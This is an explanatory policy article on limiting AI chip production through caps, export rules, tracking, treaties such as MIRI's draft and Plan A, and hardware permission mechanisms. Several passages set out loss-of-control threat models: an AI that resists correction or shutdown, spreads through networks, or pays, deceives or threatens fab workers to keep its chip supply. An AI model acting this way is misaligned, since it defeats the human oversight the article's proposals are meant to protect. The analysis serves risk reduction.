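# Controlling the production of AI chips and AI systems to reduce catastrophic risk

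## What is production control, and why might it reduce risk?

Advanced AI systems run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Researchers call the computing power these chips supply "compute". A production control is any rule on how many AI chips companies make, who may make or receive them, or who or what runs their manufacture. Governments already have some such rules, mainly export restrictions. Some researchers think that extending such rules much further could lower the chance of a catastrophe from AI. Their main reason is that a few companies make nearly all the chips on which the most capable systems depend, whereas a finished AI system is a set of files that anyone who obtains it can copy.

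Discussion of catastrophic risk from AI focuses mainly on three dangers. The first is that an AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended and that they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, which researchers call loss of control. The second is that a person, group or state might use AI to kill on a very large scale, for instance with a new pathogen. The third is that a small group might use AI to seize power that it could not otherwise take or keep. A rule that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. For example, if fewer organisations hold AI chips, fewer can misuse them, but those that have chips gain an advantage over everyone else.

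### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, and most of the designs in use come from Nvidia. According to Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the AI computing power that five large designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google accounted for roughly 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and the Chinese company Huawei 3%. These shares are measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals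 span a factor of about two.

The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips from silicon wafers. A central step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is their only supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 327 lithography systems in 2025, of which 48 were EUV machines, up from 44 EUV machines the year before. With so few sold each year, a government could plausibly track every new EUV machine to its destination.

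Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all order their processors from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Estimates of TSMC's market share depend on how the market is defined. Epoch AI puts its share of advanced fabrication at about 90%, counting as advanced the 3- to 5-nanometre generations that current AI chips use. (The nanometre figures are labels for successive generations and no longer measure any feature of the chip.) Among all foundries, which are companies that manufacture other firms' designs, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and the Chinese firm SMIC 5.4%. Zeng (2026), of the market-research company IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44% this year under a broader definition that includes companies making chips for their own products. The 90% figure is the relevant one for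 AI chips, but TSMC may not keep that share. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought products from the next generation, 2 nanometres, to market before TSMC.

Each leading AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed close to the processor, because the processor would sit idle if memory could not supply data fast enough. Three companies make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50%, 33% and 18% respectively (the figures add up to 101%). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics,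 that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip, accounting for about two-thirds of what the four American designers spent on chip components at the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory with more connections than conventional packaging can fit. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimates that Taiwanese companies held about 77% of the market for packaging data-centre AI chips in 2024, or 90% excluding the assembly of memory stacks, which is mostly done in South Korea. TSMC's competitors ASE, Amkor and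 UMC are adding CoWoS capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, and Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes a rival technique from Intel. Epoch AI assumes that the fab makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging happens about halfway through that period.

Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, and data centres link thousands of them with fast networks. Ownership of this computing power is concentrated, though less so than chip fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone held roughly a quarter. By then, designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. An Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer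 than 4 million.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 137 elements, such as helium and chip design, in 14 layers. They also distinguish between where a company is headquartered and where the work takes place. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland, while Vietnamese companies hold one position and Vietnam hosts four activities. Liu and Turobov warn that hosting a company's headquarters or its work does not by itself give a government control. In the case of the leading AI chips, the American government has authority over Nvidia, but Nvidia's processors come from a Taiwanese manufacturer that relies on Dutch machines, and most of the memory comes from Korean companies. No government controls the whole chain, so controlling production worldwide requires either an agreement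 among several governments or one government with enough leverage to get the others to cooperate.

### Three kinds of production control

A government or a treaty could limit how many AI chips companies make. The limit might apply to lithography machines, wafers, memory, packaging or finished chips, and its effects would depend on which. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output. Buyers of the rest included makers of phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A cap on advanced wafers would therefore fall mainly on ordinary electronics, and AI companies could escape much of it by outbidding phone makers for the remaining supply. A cap on HBM or packaging would affect very little besides AI chips. However,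 packaging capacity can grow quickly. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, so a limit on packaging alone would need close monitoring.

Alternatively, a government can decide who may make or receive chips without limiting the total. Export controls, which limit sales of chips or chipmaking machines to other countries, are one example. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's components explorer. A new round of American export controls then effectively closed that market. World demand for HBM did not fall as a result. The four American designers raised their orders and took nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025. A rule about recipients can therefore move chips from one country to another without reducing their number,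 so slowing the pace worldwide also requires a cap on total production.

The remaining kind of production control concerns who or what runs the factories. A rule might require that they be run by people or by conventional machines, such as industrial robots and control software that follow instructions people wrote, and it might bar AI from making some or all of the decisions. It need not change how many chips are made or where they go. Such a rule is difficult to draw up because the industry already uses AI. ASML reports that it uses AI to work out the best sequence of production phases and that its engineers use it in the field to diagnose faults in machines. A ban on all AI in chipmaking would end these uses. A narrower rule would have to distinguish AI that advises an engineer from AI that could keep a plant running without engineers.

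Use controls, by contrast, govern what people may do with existing chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes several, including mandatory reporting of training compute, privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads, and multi-party consent requirements for risky training runs. Use controls can cover the 20 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by the end of 2025, which production controls cannot affect. But unlike limits on production, they require someone to learn what chip owners are computing. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware that report or restrict its use, overlap with production controls because they are easiest to install at the factory.

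### The case for acting on hardware

Most product regulation targets harmful use, by banning the sale of unsafe goods or holding manufacturers liable for injuries. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this would not be enough for the most severe risks from AI. First, running one copy of a trained model takes relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, particularly after a leak or a theft by a hostile state. Second, the harm may not depend on how widely a model is used. A single conversation could produce the design of a pathogen, which would then spread by itself, and a model with unintended goals could spread through computer networks even if its developer had only run it internally. They observe that governments control the precursors of chemical weapons and the materials for nuclear weapons for similar reasons.

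AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. If regulators act on one of these inputs, the obvious choice is compute, which chips provide. Data and algorithms are information, which leaks. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do about people. Chips are physical objects, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time.

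The idea of restricting chip factories (fabs) to slow a dangerous technology is older than the current AI industry. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed it around 2012 in *Slowing Moore's Law*, whose title refers to the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. The worry at the time was whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software. Gwern argues that emulation would need enormous computing power, which depends on further progress in chips. That progress in turn depends on mass production in ever more advanced fabs, which are few, costly and vulnerable to state power. Gwern compares the industry to a bow tie, with fabs as the knot. Skills, tools and materials converge on a small number of fabs, and the chips they make spread into every field. On this view, anyone who wants leverage over the industry should act on the fabs.

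Both economic data and industrial accidents support this picture. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and one that TSMC was building in 2012 cost more than $9 billion, while the number of manufacturers fell from 20 in an old generation of chips to 5 in the newest. Gwern infers that this concentration comes from economies of scale and will persist, so regulation that drove the industry into smaller, scattered plants would still make chips more expensive and slow progress. Accidents have also disrupted supply. In December 2010, a voltage dip of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory by about 7.5% for the quarter. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that did a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing, and the storage company Backblaze's cost per gigabyte did not return to its earlier level until September 2013. Gwern looked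 for a rapid catch-up after the factories reopened and found none. This is suggestive but thin evidence for a claim about processors, and Gwern acknowledges that mergers among hard-drive makers in the same years may explain part of the slowdown.

*Slowing Moore's Law* acknowledges that regulating fabs would probably set a minimum price for all processing power, which would disadvantage simple embedded processors and poorer countries, and that it would disrupt the many businesses that plan on cheaper chips. "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills," Gwern writes. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that the benefits exceed these harms and asks only whether the policy could work. It rates the chance that China would join as remote. A footnote credits Anthony Berglas with an earlier proposal for a moratorium on faster computers, modeled on controls on nuclear fuel,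 and adds that Berglas no longer believes anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

Gwern's argument about limiting chips concerned brain emulation, but it is also relevant to present AI, because the successful algorithms turned out to need vast amounts of compute and their performance improves predictably as developers apply more. Gwern had expected slower hardware to delay emulation and make it more likely that AI from clever algorithms would arrive first, which implied that limits on chips would do least against the kind of AI that now exists. The industry has also changed in a way that reduces the harm Gwern worried about most. In 2012, slowing AI hardware meant slowing all advanced processors. HBM and CoWoS packaging now go almost exclusively into AI products, so a government could restrict them and leave most ordinary computing alone.

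Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, base the modern case on four properties of compute. One is that it is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields and draw over 100 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. A state could still put one underground or inside another industrial site, and seeing a data centre does not reveal what it computes. Gwern argues that fabs would also be difficult to hide because they need special construction, are very large, and use a lot of power and water.

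Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and read their speed, memory and connection bandwidth from a specification, whereas there is no good measure of a research team's talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with high barriers to newcomers and existing suppliers that cannot raise output quickly. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The paper acknowledges that some analysts think older lithography could also produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently. The paper's market shares date from about 2020 to 2023, and figures for 2025 and 2026 show much the same pattern in chip fabrication, with new competition at the margins.

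Concentration is the most important property for production control, because the other properties would help a regulator of data centres about as much as a regulator of factories. None of the properties shows that a control would do good. The nineteen authors disagree significantly about which measures are desirable. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reserving compute-based controls for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

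### Five routes to lower risk

The most direct benefit supporters hope for is delay. Fewer new chips would mean slower growth in compute and perhaps in what AI can do. That would give researchers time to make systems safer and governments time to write rules, though the delay helps only if the time is used well. A cap on production could slow compute growth soon, because much of the world's stock of chips is new. The designers in Voronoi's count shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last three months of 2025, more than a fifth of everything sold up to then. But the hope of delay assumes that capability follows compute closely, and that algorithmic progress (better methods that get more from the same chips) does not make up the difference. It also assumes that leading developers cannot take over chips that others now hold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together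 had under 4 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents, so they could in principle have increased their compute about fivefold without any new chips.

Production control could also require fabs and packaging plants to report every AI chip and its buyer. Officials would then know roughly who could train a powerful system, and how soon, before the training began. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry of this kind. Its usefulness would depend on manufacturers reporting honestly, on no large plant operating outside the system, and on officials being able to locate chips that are resold, rented or smuggled after their first sale.

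To keep dangerous actors from building powerful AI, a government can deny them chips and the machines that make chips. This works only if those actors can be identified beforehand and can neither rent compute abroad nor develop their own supply. SMIC already has a small share of the foundry market, and Huawei has a small share of the AI chip market. Denial also works only against dangers that require a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues list narrow, specialised models with dangerous capabilities among the exceptions, and a group that steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than the company needed to train it.

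Control over the supply of chips can help enforce other rules. Suppose governments agree to limit the size of training runs. A country or company that breaks the limit could lose its deliveries of new chips, and factories could fit every chip with a hardware-enabled mechanism that makes violations harder. The threat of losing deliveries works if the offender has no other supplier and its existing chips lose value fast enough that it needs new ones. Epoch AI notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is in dispute. A mechanism inside the chip must also withstand tampering by an owner with plenty of time and a laboratory.

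The last way production control might reduce risk is by keeping AI dependent on people, and rules about who runs the factories matter most here. An AI system that escaped human control would still need electricity, repairs and, in time, replacement chips, which at present it could get only from an industry that people operate. Until AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it and its machines can maintain themselves and grow in number without human labour, a system that killed or disabled the people in that industry would cut off its own supply. A rule that kept people or conventional machines in charge of chipmaking would aim to preserve this dependence after the technology to end it became available. The rule would help only if the AI planned far enough ahead to consider its chip supply, and only if existing chips would not last long enough for it to build its own factories. It also assumes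 that the people in the fabs would be free to refuse to work for the AI, and that the AI could not get their labour by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

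## What limits on AI chip production have been proposed?

No treaty or law limits how many AI chips the world makes. Researchers have drafted plans that could, though most would let production continue under inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task) until developers know how to build it safely. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI, wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 while the supply of compute keeps growing. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants large groups of AI chips to stop working unless an overseer regularly renews their permission to run.

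### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's proposal as a draft legal text with notes on precedents. It later appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and other states would join later. The two founders would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical limits, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

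An earlier draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had one international agency do most of the checking. In the current version, the United States and China would each verify compliance with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. This seems more realistic, since neither government is likely to rely on an agency for its security. But the consensus rule leaves a gap, because a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site needs the council's approval, and the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Any other country would have 24 hours to open the site and would face at most twenty such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues rely on espionage, interviews and protected whistleblowers to catch what inspectors miss.

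The agreement covers any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the text compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

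The number 16 follows from the agreement's limits on training, the computation that creates or modifies a model. MIRI would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s working at half their peak 8-bit speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of just under 16 H100s could therefore run small experiments but would need a long time to break the ban.

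Both versions set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but the current one also limits memory. *Article II* of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website counted only computing capacity, and according to a footnote, its limit was twice the one described in the book as clearly safe. The current text also covers clusters whose AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added this to stop people from training a large model across many small clusters. It makes the rule stricter for some newer chips. Nvidia's H200, for example, calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only 9 of them outside the system. The technical body could also lower the general limit, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents.

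Governments probably could not enforce such a low limit everywhere. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find small clusters, governments would have to use sales records, mandatory reporting and police work. These methods help a government find chips its citizens are hiding. They are much less useful when the government itself is hiding the chips, which is the case the United States and China would worry about most.

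Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

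Production would come under similar supervision. Inspectors would start at the plants that make HBM and processors, and would track the chips through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few companies are involved. They also argue that it would have little effect on other electronics, because inspectors can recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. This is consistent with the supply figures, since nearly all HBM already goes into AI chips.

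The agreement gives the Executive Council the option of limiting how many AI chips companies make each year, but does not itself set a cap. Any limit would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The limit would be meant to prevent stockpiling, since a country with a large reserve of chips could build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. A different article, which also limits AI research, would slow the improvement of chips by restricting research into better ways of making them and into faster or more efficient designs.

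MIRI would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Members could expect approval to sell AI chips to one another, but there would be no presumption of approval for machines. This is because an AI chip is typically used for only a few years, so selling some to the wrong buyer does limited harm, while a chip factory can produce for many years. Scher and colleagues particularly fear that a country might join, build up a chip industry with machines bought from other members, and then leave. The same argument appears in the notes to the earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website.

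States outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial when buying AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need authorisation to buy ordinary chips from members if the chips were made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. That process dates from around 2011, so the rule would affect much of everyday electronics. It would give states a strong reason to join, and MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, fabs and cloud access could contain states that still refused to join.

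Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors, but China does not accept it as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign an agreement alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for TSMC's fabs similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan would have to accept more than it does under the nuclear arrangement, because Chinese officials would share in governing inspections of its most important industry.

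If monitoring proved impossible, governments could ban the production of AI chips altogether. Scher and colleagues considered this, along with destroying existing chips. These measures would slow down a country that broke the agreement. If it still had chips, it might reach superintelligence quickly, but if it first had to rebuild the supply chain, it might need a decade or more, and the work would be conspicuous. They rejected the idea because the world would lose the benefits of present AI and because they believe monitoring can work. A ban might also make cheating more rewarding, since a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a large advantage over other countries if they had almost none, but would gain little in a world with hundreds of millions of monitored chips.

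A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate while the other members made sure that it could not later build superintelligence. *Article XV* of the earlier draft was more explicit, requiring the departing state to remove its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking machines from its territory. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this after deciding that the agreement threatened its supreme interests, which is the draft's condition for leaving. For a major power, the main deterrent would be the article that permits other members to respond to dangerous AI development with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

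Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They suggest reaching the agreement in stages, starting with domestic chip tracking and limited exchanges of information. In 2025, they judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, partly because, as of August that year, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. If models can do so, governments must also monitor what those models are used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

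### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a story about the future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI Futures Project recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but does not expect it to happen. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030, according to AI Futures Project's announcement. Under the deal, AI companies make their research public, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders.

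*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan in which the United States and China would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors and inspectors to check that they do. According to the post, this would tighten existing restrictions, but both countries would take part in the audits. The post treats this as fairly easy, because the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or states that depend closely on one of them. That underestimates the difficulty, because a government has even less control over the parts of the supply chain in an allied country than over those in its own.

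Finding the chips that companies have already sold is somewhat harder. Most are in data centres, which are difficult to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Officials would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way.

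The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as designers had sold by the end of 2025, so the untraced 1.5% would be about 3 million. A supplement to the plan, which a reader quotes in *Additional research for Plan A*, separately estimates how much AI compute China could hide without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later.

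A hidden project of this size would be a major AI company by 2025 standards, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably averaged under 1.3 million H100-equivalents each at the end of that year. The AI Futures Project argues that it would still fall behind, because about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for open AI research. In the scenario's secret-project branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the compute that everyone else devotes to research.

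This is why Plan A lets compute grow, under a ceiling set jointly by the two governments, while heavily limiting improvements in algorithms. A secret project that obtains a leaked algorithm has all of it, but it cannot copy a data centre. The reader who quoted the supplement asks what would stop such a project from rediscovering the algorithms that others have agreed not to use. The plan's answer assumes that compute is the main driver of progress, so a project with few chips would make discoveries slowly. If a few clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, 1.5 million H100-equivalents is far too many to lose track of.

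The deal relies on deterrence as well as inspection. Either government can halt the chips, so a country that tried to race ahead would expect to lose the computing power it needed. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Stopping chips kills nobody directly, so the threat is easier to believe than the threat of a nuclear strike. It may also be easier to carry out by mistake or over a minor dispute, and the damage would increase as hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on AI.

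The deal would require major political change. One commenter on the announcement objects that the scenario assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's views by 2028, including the belief that a race to superintelligence is under way. The commenter also thinks that leaders who believed this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands, a possibility that Plan A leaves out. Others dislike the amount of surveillance the deal would need. Plan A responds to sceptics in advance by asking them to compare it with other existing plans, few of which are as detailed.

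### Aguirre's chips that need permission

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes fixed limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems, which chips would help enforce. No one could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. The limit on running speed is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s working on a single system at 16-bit precision.

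Aguirre proposes that the American government begin by asking companies to pause any training run that might exceed the ceiling, while encouraging other countries to do the same. It would then require companies to register large runs and chipmakers to add security features to their products. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote overseer and would stop if permission did not arrive. The overseer would receive data on how much computing the cluster had done and its owner's requests to do more.

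After that, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Members would impose the same requirements on their chipmakers and withhold advanced hardware from countries that stayed out. Finally, chips would report directly to the agency as well as to the national overseer. The agency could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could give very strong guarantees of safety.

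Aguirre's plan controls chip production without limiting the number of chips made, because the permission system, at least in its secure form, has to be built into the chip before the customer receives it. Aguirre expects that software and firmware updates could implement some of the requirements on existing chips, but that a robust system would need new hardware. The plan therefore depends much more on engineering than MIRI's does. MIRI would put inspectors in data centres from the beginning and reduce their role if better chips arrived. Aguirre's system would require fewer government inspectors, but a flaw in one chip design could affect every cluster that used it.

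### What manufacturers can build into a chip

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) presents hardware-enabled mechanisms as tools governments can use alongside or instead of controls on where chips go. Some parts of such a mechanism must be present when the chip leaves the factory, including a secret key that identifies the chip, circuits that check whether its firmware is genuine, and packaging that shows signs of tampering. An update can use these parts but cannot add them.

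Location checks are the closest to general use. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies using its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down which country the chip is in. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reports that the American government proposed in July 2025 to explore new and existing location features to enforce export controls. Legislators from both parties welcomed the idea. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software for customers, which would be available first on its Blackwell chips. A location check could reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but not what its owner was computing.

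An offline licence limits how much a chip can be used before its owner has to request a new licence. The regulator issues a signed code for a certain amount of use, and the chip keeps count and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. The chip needs no permanent internet connection, which suits owners who keep their data centres isolated for security. Intel has used the same basic idea commercially, selling server processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, proposed using offline licences on AI chips to enforce export rules. Those licences would have to resist foreign governments, which are much stronger opponents than Intel faces when protecting its revenue.

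An off-switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as one method inspectors might use if they could not verify what a cluster was doing. If communication breaks down, a chip with an off-switch keeps running until it receives the command to stop, while a chip with a licence stops when its allowance ends. Licences are therefore better for enforcement but worse for reliability, since a failure at the licensing office could shut down computers that people depend on.

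The most ambitious designs would let governments change the rules after the chips are in use. In a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and checks the chip's work against rules that several parties have approved. The rules might at first limit the size of a training run and later require a safety test before the run could continue. No government could change the rules alone. The design could therefore suit an agreement between rivals, because neither would have to trust the other with the controls. In 2025 the proposal still consisted of designs and early prototypes.

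Scher and colleagues base their estimates of deployment time on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security. Less secure mechanisms might be ready within months, but good protection against a capable state that wanted to cheat undetected would take two to five years to develop. Replacing the world's chips with secure ones might then take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope to cut this second stage to one or two years by modifying existing chips, provided that governments have already located them. The total would be six to nine years with new chips, or three to seven with modified ones. More than a year after the report came out, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

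Governments could also install the checking equipment next to the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This conclusion carries some weight because the report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. In one scheme, technicians would install purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre. This would cover chips already sold, so governments would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. However, the scheme requires access to every relevant data centre, so governments would still need to know where the chips are.

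These mechanisms share some weaknesses. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably contain security flaws that would let owners escape monitoring. Whoever holds the keys becomes a target for spies and criminals. Buyers who fear a foreign off-switch may turn to suppliers that do not include one, which Chinese customers have at home. For these reasons, MIRI would keep inspectors on site until the technology has matured, or have owners switch the chips off.

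### How far AI chips resemble fissile material

All three plans borrow from the control of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. Aguirre wants an agency like the IAEA, Plan A adapts nuclear deterrence, and MIRI cites nuclear treaties throughout its draft. The most useful parallel is that AI developers, like bomb makers, depend on a scarce physical input. Even a developer with excellent algorithms needs chips, just as someone who knows how a bomb works still needs fissile material.

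The nuclear system also shows that states will accept intrusive checks. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh departing vehicles, or in some cases x-ray them. MIRI's stricter treatment of chipmaking machines also has a nuclear equivalent. Countries that export nuclear technology are more cautious about selling enrichment equipment than reactor fuel, because a buyer of fuel has to keep buying it.

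The comparison is weakest when inspectors try to distinguish peaceful from dangerous use. Most power reactors use uranium that is 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons generally need around 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference in a sample. They have no such test for AI chips, because the same H100 can run a chatbot one day and train a prohibited model the next.

No one knows how many chips are too many, because the compute needed for a dangerous AI system is unknown and falls as algorithms improve. MIRI set its limits low for this reason, and would let officials lower them further. By contrast, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, a quantity that follows from physics and has not changed much in decades. Every nuclear weapon also needs its own fissile material, whereas others can copy a dangerous AI model once someone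 has trained it.

Chip control has one advantage over plutonium control, because chips become outdated within years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material that a country made in the 1950s can still go into a weapon. If governments stopped chip production, the world's supply of useful AI chips would shrink without anyone having to confiscate them, and a state's hidden stockpile would lose value. It would lose value more slowly than it would if production continued, though, because nobody could buy newer chips to compete with the old ones.

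The plans also differ in how much failure they could tolerate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a fairly good record, since far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them. Scher and colleagues consider one uncontrolled superintelligence comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so by their own standard an AI agreement with the same record would have failed. Plan A could tolerate more failure, because it assumes some chips will escape and aims to keep the secret project behind. Aguirre's permission system is less like fissile-material accounting than like the coded locks that prevent a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Those locks work under favourable conditions, because the government that installs them also owns and guards the weapons.

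### Moratoria on data centres

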